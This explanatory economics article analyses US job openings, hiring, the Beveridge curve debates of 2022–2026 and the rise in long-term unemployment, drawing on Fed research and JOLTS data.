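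The think tank Employ America warned about such problems in 2022, when openings were near their peak. It argued that the Federal Reserve would raise interest rates too far if it relied on openings, and that employment, pay growth, hiring and quits were more reliable guides. The figures for 2022 give this view some support. V/U was well over 50% higher than in 2019, but the hires rate had risen only from 3.9% to 4.2%. Part of that gap is to be expected because, as in the example of the town, each extra opening adds fewer hires than the last.

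Unemployed people may be unable to get some openings because employers want to hire someone who already has a job. *The Dual Beveridge Curve*, a St. Louis Fed working paper, models two separate markets, one for openings aimed at unemployed people and one for "poaching" openings aimed at people with jobs. Using US data from 1978 to 2024, it estimates that the poaching share of openings has risen significantly since the mid-2010s. MNI, a financial news service, reported an estimate that poaching openings grew from roughly half of all postings to more than three-quarters after the pandemic. Bass and Restrepo-Echavarria (2025), in *The Beveridge Curve's Predictive Power*, argue that the type of opening therefore matters when judging how tight the market is.

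If three-quarters of October's openings were of this kind, about 1.9 million were left for 7.1 million unemployed people. The ratio would then be 0.27, or nearly four unemployed people per opening. This would explain how the market can feel very weak to someone without work when the ratio for all openings is about 1.

But JOLTS does not ask employers whom they want to hire, so the split is estimated with a model. The model also makes the strong assumption that the two markets are separate. Many employers would take a good candidate, employed or unemployed, and poaching a worker may start a vacancy chain that ends with an unemployed person getting a job.

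### Who is missing from the denominator

The ratio's denominator counts only unemployed workers, which leaves out most of the people who compete for jobs. The San Francisco Fed economists found a monthly job-finding rate of 25% for January 2026. At that rate, about 1.8 million of the 7.1 million people unemployed in October would have found work within a month. Employers made 5.37 million hires that October, so roughly two-thirds of the people they hired were already employed or outside the labour force.

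The ratio of job openings to unemployed workers (V/U) leaves out people who want a new job but are employed or outside the labour force, so it can mislead when their number changes. If employed people stop looking because they are afraid to move, an unemployed person has fewer rivals for each opening, but V/U stays the same. If unemployed people give up looking, V/U rises and the market appears tighter, although no one has found a job. Some of that may have happened in November 2026. *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026) attributes that month's fall in unemployment to people leaving the labour force, which shrank by about 178,000 while payrolls fell by 6,000. One month of a noisy survey is weak evidence for this, and Berger attributes much of the mismatch to noise.

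The Bureau adopts new population totals each year without correcting earlier years, which also puts a break in the count of unemployed people. Berger shows that such a break can reverse the measured change in the labour force, which fell by 1 million over the year to November in the published figures but grew by 337,000 in an experimental series that removes the break. However, this gap of 1.3 million is less than 1% of the labour force, and an error of the same proportion in the count of unemployed people would change V/U by only about 0.01.

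### Hires per opening and the puzzle of October 2026

Dividing hires by openings gives a rough idea of how quickly employers fill jobs. The 2011 figures come from Michaillat and Saez, those for October 2025 and 2026 from Sellers, and those for December 2025 from the first estimates by the Bureau of Labor Statistics.

| | Openings (millions) | Hires (millions) | Hires per opening |
|---|---|---|---|
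| 2011, monthly average | 3.43 | 4.31 | 1.26 |
| October 2025 | 7.17 | 5.19 | 0.72 |
| December 2025 | 6.5 | 5.3 | 0.8 |
| October 2026 | 7.74 | 5.37 | 0.69 |

Openings are counted at one moment and hires over a whole month, so a ratio of 0.69 hires per opening does not mean that 31% of openings go unfilled. If the number of openings is steady and every hire fills one of them, the average opening lasts 1 ÷ 0.69 months, or about six weeks. By the same calculation, it lasted less than three and a half weeks in 2011. Jobs fill quickly when unemployment is high, as it was then, and slowly when workers are scarce, as in the spring of 2022, when there was only about half a hire per opening.

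Hires per job opening fell from 0.72 to 0.69 over the year to October 2026, as openings rose by 8% and hires by nearly 4%. A fall is unsurprising, because hires would be expected to grow more slowly than openings. Finance and insurance, where openings more than doubled, accounts for most of the change. Without that industry, the figure would have gone from about 0.73 to 0.72. The comparison is also unreliable because the shutdown disrupted the survey in autumn 2025. ZipRecruiter's *October Job Openings Rise, Hinting at a Labor Market Rebound* noted at the time that the September estimates used only partial data.

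The level of hiring is harder to explain. There were a similar number of openings per unemployed person in 2019, when the hires rate was 3.9%. At that rate, employers would have made about 6.2 million hires in October 2026, some 800,000 more than they did. KSL reported that on 1 December the economist Carl Weinberg told clients that weak hiring might mean less demand for labour or trouble finding qualified workers, and that "no one knows which". Three days later, after the November jobs report, Weinberg favoured the second explanation, calling the report "awesomely strong" and the economy at or very near full employment.

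There are at least four possible explanations, and they make different predictions:

| Explanation | Pay | Unemployed people | Data that would test it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suitable workers are scarce | Rises faster | Find jobs quickly if they have the right skills | Pay offered in new advertisements; qualified applicants per opening |
| Employers are in no hurry to hire | Rises slowly | Find jobs slowly | Interviews and offers per opening; listings withdrawn without a hire |
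| Openings are aimed at people with jobs | Rises for those who switch | Find jobs slowly | What each new hire was doing before |
| Hires lag behind openings | Changes little at first | Find jobs faster after some months | JOLTS figures for the following months |

Slow pay growth is evidence against a general shortage of workers, because employers who were desperate for staff would probably be offering more. According to Rainey, hourly earnings rose by 3.0% over the year to November, while prices rose by about 3.7%. Berger puts earnings growth over the latest three months at an annual rate of 3.65%, which is still no faster than inflation.

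Some industries may still be short of workers. Sellers reports that in health care and social assistance, the openings rate rose from 5.4% to 6.0% over the year, while the hires rate fell from 3.1% to 2.7%. Staff were leaving less often, so employers had fewer people to replace, but that alone should have reduced openings too. The combination of more openings and fewer hires suggests that employers had difficulty filling jobs, although slow recruiting or unattractive pay would produce the same pattern.

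The behaviour of employed workers fits the third explanation. Sellers cites an estimate by the job sites Indeed and Glassdoor that about 349,000 fewer people quit each month than workers' dissatisfaction would predict. If employers mainly want people who already have jobs, and those people aren't leaving them, openings will accumulate without helping unemployed people. The second explanation fits the slow growth in pay equally well. Slow selection could also contribute, for instance if AI-written applications leave employers with more to sift through.

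A lag may explain some of the gap in 2026, since a job still open on 30 October could not be filled until later. Berger's *JOLTS Preview (October)* (2026) finds that hiring had risen by 1.7% from the second half of 2025 and that job-finding rates were starting to recover. Online postings at Indeed were also rising, which makes it less likely that the increase in openings is just sampling noise in JOLTS. But Berger does not expect the recovery to bring hiring back to normal. Berger's *JOLTS Recap (September)* (2026) estimates that the improving economy had added only 0.03 percentage points to the hires rate, and would add another 0.10 if unemployment fell back to 3.4%. On this rough estimate, a further 0.4 to 0.5 points of the weakness are unrelated to the business cycle.

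## The Beveridge curve

When employers have more jobs to fill, unemployment is usually lower. On a chart with the unemployment rate on the horizontal axis and the openings rate on the vertical axis, most months fall along a line that slopes down, called the Beveridge curve after the British economist William Beveridge. In 2022 economists used it to predict how far unemployment would rise as openings fell from their peak, and some prominent economists were badly wrong. More recently, others have used it to warn that unemployment could suddenly jump.

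### Deriving the curve

A common version of the matching function, which relates hires to the numbers of job seekers and openings, is

*H* = *A* × *U*ᵃ × *V*¹⁻ᵃ

where *H* is the number of unemployed people hired in a month, *U* is the number of unemployed people and *V* is the number of openings. *A* is matching efficiency (not the constant in Michaillat and Saez's formula), and *a* is a number between 0 and 1. The exponents add up to one, so doubling both job seekers and openings doubles hires. If 1 − *a* is 0.3, doubling openings alone raises hires by 23%, because 2 to the power 0.3 is 1.23.

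Dividing both sides by *U* gives the job-finding rate, which depends only on matching efficiency and tightness:

*f* = *A* × (*V*/*U*)¹⁻ᵃ

Substituting this for *f* in the steady-state condition, *s*(1 − *u*) = *fu*, where *s* is the monthly rate of job loss, and writing *v* for openings as a share of the labour force, gives the Beveridge curve:

*s*(1 − *u*) = *A* × (*v*/*u*)¹⁻ᵃ × *u*

The curve slopes down because fewer openings mean a smaller chance of finding work, so unemployed people search for longer and their number grows.

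Figura and Waller (2022), in *What does the Beveridge curve tell us about the likelihood of a soft landing?*, estimated the matching function from US data for 2009 to 2019. They found a matching efficiency of 0.27 and an exponent on tightness, 1 − *a*, of 0.3. With those values and a job-loss rate of 1.1% a month, the equation gives these results:

| Openings (% of labour force) | Tightness | Job-finding rate | Unemployed people hired per opening | Unemployment rate |
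|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.0 | 2.3 | 34% | 0.15 | 3.1% |
| 4.6 | 1.3 | 29% | 0.23 | 3.7% |
| 2.2 | 0.4 | 21% | 0.48 | 4.9% |

Openings fall by 2.4 percentage points at each step, but unemployment rises by 0.6 points at the first step and 1.3 at the second. When there are more than two openings for each unemployed person, most openings go unfilled for a long time, so removing some reduces hiring only slightly. When openings are scarce, employers fill them quickly, so each lost opening reduces hiring more. The curve is therefore steep on the left of the chart, where unemployment is low, and flatter on the right.

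### What shifts the curve

Rearranging the equation shows what determines the position of the curve:

*u*/(1 − *u*) × (*v*/*u*)¹⁻ᵃ = *s*/*A*

At a given level of openings, unemployment depends only on the ratio of job loss to matching efficiency. In the example with openings at 4.6%, a 10% rise in job loss would lift unemployment from 3.7% to 4.2%, and so would a 10% fall in matching efficiency. Matching efficiency falls if, for instance, the people losing jobs are builders in one state and the openings are for nurses in another. *What Does the Beveridge Curve Tell Us about the Likelihood of Soft Landings?* (Figura and Waller, 2024) found that matching efficiency dropped around the 2007–09 recession and never returned to its earlier level.

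In a recession employers both cut openings and lay people off. The economy moves down the curve while the curve shifts outward, so the data points trace a flatter line than the curve for any fixed rate of job loss. In 2010 the openings rate fell to 1.8%. With the job loss rate fixed at 1.1%, the equation would put unemployment at about 5.3%, but the actual rate was close to 10%. Most of the difference came from higher job loss and lower matching efficiency.

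The formula also implies that a labour market can become low-hire and low-fire without leaving its Beveridge curve. If job loss and matching efficiency both fell by 10%, the curve would not move, but unemployed people would take about 11% longer to find work at any given tightness.

O'Trakoun (2026), in *A JOLTing Labor Market Situation?*, found that recent combinations of openings and unemployment fitted the Beveridge curve for 2000–2020, but that the hires rate no longer fitted its old relation with unemployment. Before the pandemic, a hires rate of 3.3% would have corresponded to unemployment of 6% to 10%, but in January 2026 unemployment was 4.3%. The two results differ partly because the simple curve leaves out moves between employers, which the hires rate includes.

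### How much do fewer openings reduce job finding?

The exponent on tightness determines how much harder it becomes to find a job when openings fall. Published estimates range from about 0.3 to 0.5. Between early 2023 and early 2026, tightness roughly halved. With an exponent of 0.5, the job-finding rate should have fallen from 30% to 21%, since the square root of a half is 0.71, but it fell only to 25%. An exponent of about 0.26 would match that fall, because 0.5 to the power 0.26 is about 25 ÷ 30.

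A more precise calculation uses the openings rates that O'Trakoun gives for January 2023 (6.2%) and January 2026 (4.2%). Together with the unemployment rates for those months, they imply that tightness fell by about 46%, which puts the exponent at 0.29, almost the same as the 0.3 that Figura and Waller estimated from the decade before the pandemic. Their 2024 estimate is 0.38, but it uses a different measure of job finding that corrects for people who find work and lose it again between two monthly interviews. Converting the 30% and 25% in a similar way gives roughly 0.34.

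Another possibility is that the exponent is 0.5 and the count of openings at the peak was inflated. Tightness would then have fallen by only 31%, and more than a quarter of the openings at the peak would have been of no use to unemployed people, beyond any such share in 2026. No survey shows whether this was the case. Alternatively, an 18% rise in matching efficiency would produce the same numbers. Two observations are not enough to tell these explanations apart, but the low exponent is the simplest because it also fits the data from before the pandemic.

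If the exponent is about 0.3, the fall in tightness explains the whole fall in the average job-finding rate. There is then no need to assume that unemployed people have become less suited to the jobs on offer, whether because of AI or anything else. AI could still be one reason employers have fewer openings.

### The soft-landing dispute of 2022

In the spring of 2022, with inflation close to 7%, the Federal Reserve was raising interest rates and hoping for a "soft landing", in which inflation would fall without a recession. In a speech that May, Christopher Waller, one of its governors, argued that employers could cut job openings substantially with little effect on unemployment. In July the economists Olivier Blanchard, Alex Domash and Lawrence Summers argued the opposite in *Bad News for the Fed from the Beveridge Space*.

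The main evidence against a soft landing was historical. Summers and Domash (2022) wrote that job openings had never fallen substantially without a significant rise in unemployment. Money and Banking's *Can vacancies plunge without a significant rise of unemployment?* examined data going back to 1950 and also concluded that a soft landing was very unlikely, though possible in theory.

They also thought the curve had shifted outward. They estimated that matching efficiency had fallen by 20% during the pandemic and that more workers needed to move between industries. Ball, Leigh and Mishra (2022) agreed that a given level of openings now went with higher unemployment. In their analysis, how far unemployment would have to rise to reduce inflation depended partly on whether this shift would last.

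Waller and Andrew Figura, an economist at the Federal Reserve, replied on 29 July. They accepted the history but thought it a poor guide, because openings had never been so high relative to unemployment. They calculated that, from that point on the curve, cutting the openings rate from 7% to its pre-pandemic peak of 4.6% would raise unemployment by about one percentage point or less, leaving it below 5%.

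Figura and Waller also objected to how Blanchard, Domash and Summers had used the matching function. The three economists had held hires constant along the curve and left out job loss. In Figura and Waller's view, this gave them the combinations of openings and unemployment that produce a given number of hires, which is a different curve from the Beveridge curve. It also meant using hires to measure both matching efficiency and the movement of workers between industries. If matching efficiency rose while openings and unemployment stayed the same, the method would wrongly count the resulting rise in hires as extra movement between industries.

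In *Almost as good as it gets-but will it last?*, Waller (2024) described labour demand as the sum of filled jobs and openings, so when demand falls, one or the other has to shrink. With 12 million openings and only 6 million unemployed people, he found it hard to believe that firms would start by laying off workers.

Blanchard, Domash and Summers replied that the argument was "entirely unconvincing" and that the Federal Reserve paper contained "misleading conclusions, errors, and factual mistakes" (quoted in Bloomberg, *Is a 'Soft Landing' Plausible at This Point?*, 2022).

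Much of the disagreement was about layoffs. Figura and Waller's calculations show how much each assumption matters when the openings rate falls from 7% to 4.6%:

| Change in job loss | Rise in unemployment, Figura and Waller's 2022 estimates | Rise with an exponent of 0.45 and matching efficiency down 20% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6 points | 1.4 points |
| Up 10% | 1.1 points | 2.2 points |
| Up 25% | 1.9 points | 3.6 points |
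| Up 50% | 3.2 points | 6.0 points |

If job loss stayed the same, unemployment would rise by only 1.4 percentage points, even under the less favourable assumptions about matching. If job loss rose by about 50%, as it did in 2007–09, it would cause a severe recession under either set of assumptions. The curve could not show whether layoffs would rise. Figura and Waller assumed they would not, reasoning that an openings rate of 4.6% would still mean strong demand for workers.

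### Who was right

Figura and Waller were right. In a May 2022 speech, Waller predicted that unemployment would rise from 3.7% to 4.2% if the openings rate fell from 7.5% to 4.5%. According to O'Trakoun's figures, the openings rate fell to 4.5% in January 2025, and unemployment had been 4.1% the month before. There was no recession, and inflation had fallen substantially.

For much of this period, unemployment rose even less than they expected. By September 2023 it had risen by 0.2 percentage points, while their equation implied a rise of 0.6. They attribute the difference to a small fall in job loss of about 5%. Pay growth also slowed sharply, as they had expected. In their model, pay depends linearly on labour market tightness, so it responds to a fall in openings even when hiring barely does.

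Figura and Waller offer three possible reasons why layoffs stayed low. Layoffs normally respond much less than job finding to a mild slowdown, and account for only about a third of the ups and downs in unemployment. Firms that had struggled to hire in 2021 and 2022 may have been hoarding labour. And the pandemic may have forced a burst of job changes between industries, causing layoffs that later faded. Ahn and Rudd (2025), in *(Re-)Connecting Inflation and the Labor Market*, give some support to the third reason, finding that changes in the kind of movement between jobs that comes with job losses were an important driver of the soft landing.

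If that is correct, part of the success came from an inward shift of the curve rather than from its steepness. Figura and Waller also found that openings fell steeply with little rise in unemployment in all four regions of the United States, and in Britain, Canada and Australia. The US result is therefore unlikely to be a fluke, but all these places had also been through the pandemic, so the comparison does not distinguish a steep curve from one that was shifting back.

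Economists still disagree about the shape of the curve. In *Revisiting the Phillips and Beveridge Curves*, Benigno and Eggertsson point out that existing models' predictions depend heavily on the exponents in the matching function, whose values are still disputed. They propose a curve that becomes almost vertical once the labour market passes a threshold into a labour shortage. Both versions fit the events of 2022 to 2024, but they differ on how the curve behaves once the shortage is over.

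### The warning about a kink

In January 2024 Waller warned that unemployment would rise significantly if the job openings rate fell below 4.5%. By the summer the rate was 4.9%, and he said in *Getting Closer* (Waller, 2024) that he saw more risk of higher unemployment than he had "for a long time". Benigno and Eggertsson gave a similar warning about the ratio of openings to unemployed workers falling below 1, in a passage reprinted by Job Market Monitor (2024).

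The warning became more urgent in the autumn of 2025. Axios' *The worrying kink in this job openings, unemployment curve* plotted monthly data since 2000, excluding the pandemic, and described a bend where the curve went from nearly vertical to nearly horizontal. In August 2025 the openings rate and the unemployment rate were both 4.3%, right at the bend. Tim Duy, an economist at SGH Macro Advisors, said that without a floor under the labour market "you could have a big rise in unemployment". According to a newswire headline reposted on Metals Mine (2025), Powell said that October that further declines in openings might well start to show up in unemployment. O'Trakoun repeated the warning in March 2026.

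Openings did fall further, but only a little and not for long. The table shows what happened to unemployment:

| | Openings rate | Unemployment rate |
|---|---|---|
| Spring 2022 | 7.5% | 3.7% |
| August 2025 | 4.3% | 4.3% |
| December 2025 | 4.0% | 4.4% |
| October 2026 | 4.6% | 4.1% |

The December unemployment rate is from Berger (2026), *JOLTS Preview (September)*, and the openings rates for 2022, December 2025 and October 2026 are from Irwin. The August 2025 figures are the ones Axios had before the annual revision, so the exact size of the autumn fall is uncertain.

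Between August and December 2025 unemployment rose by about 0.1 points, with a brief peak of 4.5% in November. This is roughly what the smooth curve predicts. With an exponent of 0.3 and no change in job loss, a fall in openings from 4.3% to 4.0% should raise unemployment by 0.12 points. The recovery was just as gradual. Starting from December's figures, the same equation predicts unemployment of 4.14% when openings return to 4.6%, the rate recorded in October 2026.

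The match is this close partly by luck, because both surveys are noisy and job loss did not stay the same. Berger attributes a good part of the improvement in 2026 to lower layoffs. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Job Openings and Labor Turnover Summary* (2026), employers laid off or discharged 324,000 fewer people in October 2026 than a year earlier.

The matching function bends gradually. Even a fall in openings from 4.0% to 3.0% would raise unemployment only to about 4.9% if job loss stayed constant. The dots in the Axios chart turn almost horizontal because openings fell that low only in and after recessions, when layoffs had also risen. The events of 2025–26 are therefore a weak test of the warning. They show that openings can dip slightly below 4.3% without a surge in unemployment, but not what would happen if openings fell to 3% and firms began to lay people off. Layoffs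 are a better indicator of a sudden rise in unemployment than the openings rate.

### The Chicago Fed's model

The simple equation treats job loss and matching efficiency as given. *The U.S. Labor Market* (Brave, Cole, Butters and colleagues, Chicago Fed, April 2026) tries to estimate what moved openings and unemployment, and to forecast both. It uses a vector autoregression, a statistical model that predicts each variable in a set from the recent past of all of them. The model includes 18 quarterly series from 1955 to 2025, among them employment, pay, prices, investment and household wealth.

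Every quarter the predictions miss by some amount. To interpret these misses, the economists assumed that they came from five kinds of shock, or unexpected change, and that each kind moves the variables in a characteristic set of directions. This method is called sign restriction. The table shows the assumed immediate effect of each shock, in the direction that raises employment:

| Shock | Unemployment | Openings | Labour-force participation | Inflation |
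|---|---|---|---|---|
| More people enter the labour force | Up | Up | Up | Down |
| Matching becomes more efficient | Down | Down | Down | Down |
| Wage bargaining shifts in employers' favour | Down | Up | Down | Down |
| Aggregate supply rises | Down | Up | Up | Down |
| Aggregate demand rises | Down | Up | Up | Up |

For example, if unemployment and openings both fall unexpectedly, better matching is a likely cause. If unemployment falls while openings, participation and inflation rise, the likely cause is stronger demand. Of the five shocks, the first two shift the Beveridge curve because they move unemployment and openings in the same direction, while the other three move the economy along it. In practice several shocks arrive at once, so the method yields a range of possible estimates of each shock's contribution, and the economists report the median.

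They find that strong demand was the main reason for very low unemployment in 2022 and 2023. Its effect then faded, and labour-supply shocks became the main force holding unemployment down. The fall in openings came mostly from shocks to wage bargaining and matching efficiency in 2023 and 2024, and more recently about equally from aggregate demand and aggregate supply. By the end of 2025, the combined shocks were mostly moving the economy along the Beveridge curve.

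These results complicate the explanation of the soft landing. When Brave and colleagues gave the model only data up to early 2022, it predicted that unemployment would rise as openings fell. Instead, both fell over the next year, so the curve shifted inward. Figura and Waller had found hardly any change in matching efficiency over the same period, but they compare job finding directly with tightness, while Brave and colleagues infer matching efficiency from the directions in which several variables moved.

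### The forecast and the outcome

In their main forecast, which runs to the end of 2028, the Chicago Fed economists expected openings to settle at just under 4% and unemployment to edge up to about 4.5%. They noted that such a small rise would be unusual, since unemployment has tended to climb quickly once it starts rising. They also ran four alternative scenarios. A jump in claims for unemployment benefits took unemployment to about 4.75%, while lower participation and lower household wealth each took it to a little above 4.5%. In the fourth scenario, business investment grew faster, perhaps because more firms adopted AI or because of recent tax and spending measures. Unemployment then fell and openings slowly rose, both to a little above 4%.

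By October 2026 unemployment was 4.1% and the openings rate was 4.6%. The labour market was clearly stronger than in the main forecast and closest to the higher-investment scenario, though openings had already risen further than in that scenario. The Chicago Fed economists describe openings as a share of the labour force, but October's figure was about 4.5% on that definition, so the difference in definitions explains very little of the gap between the forecast and the outcome.

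The model has no variable for AI, so the scenario does not establish that AI investment caused the recovery. The economists entered a higher path for investment and calculated what usually goes with it, and other sources of strong demand could produce similar figures for openings and unemployment. The forecast also has more than two years left to run. Still, AI can raise employment through spending on data centres and equipment while reducing the need for some workers.

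### The natural Beveridge curve

*The Natural Beveridge Curve*, a Richmond Fed article by Anderson and Lubik (2026), separates lasting changes from temporary ones in another way, using a model whose coefficients can drift over time. The article defines the natural rates of unemployment and job openings as the levels the model forecasts for the medium term, once temporary disturbances have faded. The natural Beveridge curve plots one natural rate against the other and is much flatter than the ordinary curve.

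They estimate that at the end of 2025 the natural openings rate was 4.0% and the natural unemployment rate was 4.3%. Actual openings and unemployment were very close to these rates. By these estimates, the labour market that Axios had described as precarious was near its normal long-run state, and by October 2026 it was tighter than normal. A general shortage of openings is therefore unlikely to explain the low hires rate.

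Anderson and Lubik trace a rise in the natural openings rate back to 2010, and suggest that the internet made jobs cheaper to advertise while matching became less efficient. The natural rate peaked at 5.1% in early 2022, and they conclude that much of the surge in openings after the pandemic was structural. But by their own figures, the natural rate fell by 1.1 points from the peak to the end of 2025, while the actual rate fell by about 3.5, which suggests a smaller structural role, at about a third of the fall.

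Even that third may be too high. The natural rates are forecasts based on recent data, so a large temporary disturbance can shift them too. For instance, the natural unemployment rate jumped in the pandemic recession of 2020, although most people who lost their jobs that spring soon returned to work.

### Why the curve cannot identify AI as a cause

AI could affect the Beveridge curve in several ways, but other causes could have the same effects. If firms need fewer new staff because of AI, they cut openings and the economy moves down the curve, as it does when interest rates rise. If AI removes jobs in one occupation and creates them in another, the curve shifts outward, as it would after a collapse in house-building. Large numbers of AI-written applications could make matching less efficient, as could a growing distance between where people live and where the jobs are. If AI investment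 raises demand, the economy moves up the curve, as it would after a tax cut.

Some of these effects could also cancel out. Suppose AI made it harder for unemployed graduates to find suitable work, while employers who were unsure what the technology would do kept their staff. Matching efficiency and job loss would both fall, and the curve might not move.

The Beveridge curve counts against the claim that AI is already pushing large numbers of people out of work and leaving them without the skills for the remaining jobs. If that were happening, unemployment should be unusually high for the number of openings, but the latest points fit the curve from before the pandemic. Past points vary widely around that curve, though, so a small effect could easily go undetected.

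A national curve also combines every occupation, so an extra opening for a financial analyst counts the same as one for a cook. Irwin notes that much of the increase in openings in October 2026 came from white-collar fields that seem especially vulnerable to AI, such as finance and professional services. This is some evidence against the view that AI is already destroying demand for such workers, though it covers only one month. Separating AI from the other causes requires data on which workers and firms are exposed to it.

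## The share of unemployed people out of work for six months or more

Unemployment fell to 4.0% in November 2026, but those still unemployed had typically been looking for work for longer. Berger reports that 28.0% of them had been looking for at least 27 weeks, the largest share since December 2021. Half of all unemployed people had been looking for more than 12.2 weeks, the highest median in five years. Katarína Borovičková writes in the Richmond Fed's *The Rise in Long-Term Unemployment* (2026) that long-term unemployment typically rises like this in a recession, but the United States has not had one since 2022.

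### Three measures that can disagree

The number of long-term unemployed people, their share of all unemployed people and their share of the labour force do not always rise and fall together. Their share of the labour force equals the unemployment rate multiplied by their share of all unemployed people. In November 2026 it was 4.0% × 28.0%, or about 1.1%.

The table uses monthly counts from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, except in the first and last rows. For April 2010, the Congressional Research Service (2014) gives the share of the labour force, and the other two figures are estimated from that share. The last row uses Berger's share.

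| | Long-term unemployed (millions) | Share of unemployed people | Share of labour force |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2010 | about 7 | about 45% | 4.5% |
| April 2020 | 0.9 | 4% | 0.6% |
| March 2021 | 4.2 | 43% | 2.6% |
| February 2023 | 1.1 | 17.8% | 0.6% |
| December 2025 | 1.9 | 26.0% | 1.1% |
| November 2026 | 1.9 | 28.0% | 1.1% |

In April 2010, 4.5% of the labour force had been unemployed for six months or more, the highest rate since the Bureau of Labor Statistics began collecting these data in 1948. That rate is now a quarter as high, but the share of unemployed people who have been out of work that long is still well over half what it was then.

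The share of unemployed people out of work for six months or more can be misleading. It fell from 19% in February 2020 to 4% in April, during the worst wave of job losses in the survey's history. This happened because most of the roughly 23 million people unemployed in April had only just lost their jobs. The share reached 43% a year later, when the economy was recovering.

The share also varies from month to month. It fell from 27.3% in June 2026 to 25.5% in July. O'Trakoun (2026) called this "a bit of positive news" in *Beyond the Unemployment Rate*, but asked for more months of data. By October the share had risen to 27.6%, according to the Bureau's *The Employment Situation* (2026).

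All these figures measure time spent searching, and some people start searching before they lose a job. Someone who looked for four months while still employed could enter the long-term count after about ten weeks without work. *The Ins and Outs of Long-Term Unemployment* (Borovičková and Macaluso, 2026) finds that such cases contributed only modestly to the recent rise. The median covers only searches still in progress, although Gigafact's *Has long-term unemployment increased between May 2025 and 2026 in the US?* (2026) described a median of 11 weeks as the time it takes to find a job.

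### What the share would be if everyone had the same chance

Suppose that *I* people become unemployed every month and that each unemployed person has the same chance, *f*, of finding work in any month. Of each month's group, a fraction 1 − *f* is still unemployed after one month, (1 − *f*)² after two and (1 − *f*)⁶ after six. Adding up all the groups gives *I* ÷ *f* unemployed people, of whom *I*(1 − *f*)⁶ ÷ *f* have been unemployed for at least six months. Dividing the second number by the first gives the long-term share:

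long-term share = (1 − *f*)⁶

If the number of people who become unemployed each month is steady, its size does not affect the share out of work for six months or more, because it changes long-term and total unemployment in the same proportion.

The formula gives a long-term share of 12% at the job-finding rate of early 2023 (30%) and 18% at the rate of January 2026 (25%), a rise of 6 percentage points. The actual share rose by 7 points, from about 18% in February 2023 to 25% in January 2026, so the lower job-finding rate can account for most of the increase.

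The actual share was 6 or 7 percentage points higher than predicted on both dates. The true gap is probably larger, because people also leave unemployment by stopping their job search, and counting those exits would lower the predicted share.

One possible reason for the gap is that some people find work much faster than others. Suppose 100 people lose their jobs, and 50 of them have a 50% chance of finding work each month while the other 50 have a 10% chance. In the first month, 30 people find work. After six months, 27 are still unemployed, compared with 12 if everyone had a 30% chance. Almost all of the 27 come from the slower group, so the job-finding rate falls from 30% in the first month to 11% in the seventh, although nobody's own chances have changed. Economists call this dynamic selection.

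The other possible reason is duration dependence, in which a person's own chances of finding work fall as the search goes on. Skills may fade, people may lose touch with contacts, or employers may assume that other firms had good reason to turn the applicant down. If duration dependence is strong, a period of weak hiring leaves people harder to employ even after openings recover. If the pattern is instead mostly selection, the long-term unemployed are about as employable as they were when they lost their jobs.

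### The résumé experiments

In *Duration Dependence and Labor Market Conditions*, Kroft, Lange and Notowidigdo (2013) tested whether employers hold long spells of unemployment against applicants. They sent fictitious résumés to real job postings in 100 US cities, which let them vary the length of unemployment without changing the applicant. The chance of a callback, or invitation to interview, fell significantly as the spell got longer, with most of the decline in the first eight months.

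Later experiments had conflicting results. In *Determinants of Callbacks to Job Applications*, Farber, Silverman and von Wachter (2016) sent fictitious applications for administrative jobs from experienced, college-educated women, and found no relationship between callbacks and the length of unemployment. Applicants aged 50 or over got fewer callbacks, as did those who had taken a low-level job in the meantime. Their slides for *Audit Study of Application Callbacks* list other conflicting results from 2014. Ghayad found that callbacks fell during the first six months, while Nunley and colleagues found no effect. In Sweden, Eriksson and Rooth found no effect for college graduates, and none in the first six months for less skilled workers.

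The earlier findings might conflict because Kroft and colleagues used younger applicants. Farber, Herbst and colleagues tested this in *Whom Do Employers Want?* (2018), using applicants of many ages. They found that people who had been unemployed for 52 weeks got fewer callbacks, but they could not reconcile the earlier findings.

Even a steep fall in callbacks does not necessarily keep many people from finding a job. *Statistical Discrimination and Duration Dependence in the Job Finding Rate*, by Jarosch and Pilossoph, models employers who discriminate against the long-term unemployed as sharply as the experiments suggest, and finds only a modest effect on job finding. Applicants lose out only if the interviews they were denied would have led to an offer, and few of those interviews would have.

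### Following real job seekers

Studies of real people can measure what the experiments leave out, but they need another way to separate selection from duration dependence. Cederlöf and Roman (2025), in *Duration Dependence and Job Search over the Spell*, used 2.4 million monthly reports of applications and interviews by unemployed Swedes. Across all job seekers, the chance of an interview fell by about 6% for each month of unemployment. Comparing each person only with themselves earlier in the same spell, it fell by about 0.8% a month. Over six months, the declines come to 31% and 5%. Duration dependence therefore accounted for only 10–14% of the overall decline. People also did not search less as time went on, at least until they had found a job.

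*Duration Dependence and Heterogeneity* (Bhagia, 2023) compared Americans who lost stable, full-time jobs with more than two months' notice to those who had one to two months' notice. In the first 12 weeks, the exit rate from unemployment was 7 percentage points higher for the long-notice group, mainly because more of them went straight to a new job. After that, it was lower. This later difference shows how much workers vary, because if they were all alike, the early exits would not have changed who remained, and the two groups should have had the same exit rate from then on.

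Bhagia's results allow for more duration dependence than the Swedish ones, but only early in the search. The exit rate fell by 43.6% over the first five months, and changes in who remained unemployed explained a quarter of that fall. An individual's chances of leaving unemployment then improved until benefits ran out, and stayed level afterwards. Everyone in Bhagia's sample had held a full-time job with health insurance for at least six months, so the sample is more uniform than the unemployed population as a whole, which limits how much selection can lower the exit rate.

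Alvarez, Borovičková and Shimer, in *Decomposing Duration Dependence in a Stopping Time Model*, compared repeated spells out of work for the same Austrian workers and also concluded that selection is a critical source of the decline. Mueller and Spinnewijn (2023), in *The Nature of Long-Term Unemployment*, reach a similar result with Swedish records, but find that selection explains little of how job finding rises and falls with the economy. Selection is therefore a poor explanation for the rise in the long-term share since 2023, even though it is a good one for why the long-term unemployed find work slowly in any year.

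### Who is leaving unemployment more slowly

Borovičková and Macaluso attribute almost all of the recent rise in long-term unemployment to people leaving unemployment more slowly. A smaller share of unemployed people find jobs each month, and a smaller share give up looking. The rate at which employed people become unemployed has stayed low.

The rate at which people leave unemployment has held up reasonably well for those in their first five weeks without work and has fallen most for those past 27 weeks. The gap between these groups widens in recessions, but Borovičková and Macaluso say this is the first time it has widened in an expansion.

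In O'Trakoun's figures, an average of 14.3% of long-term unemployed people found work each month in the year to July 2026, and the rate had been falling since early 2025. The rate for people unemployed for 27 to 52 weeks had been roughly flat for three years. The rate for people who had been searching for more than a year had fallen more since 2022, and it dipped below its 2016–19 level in 2026 before recovering.

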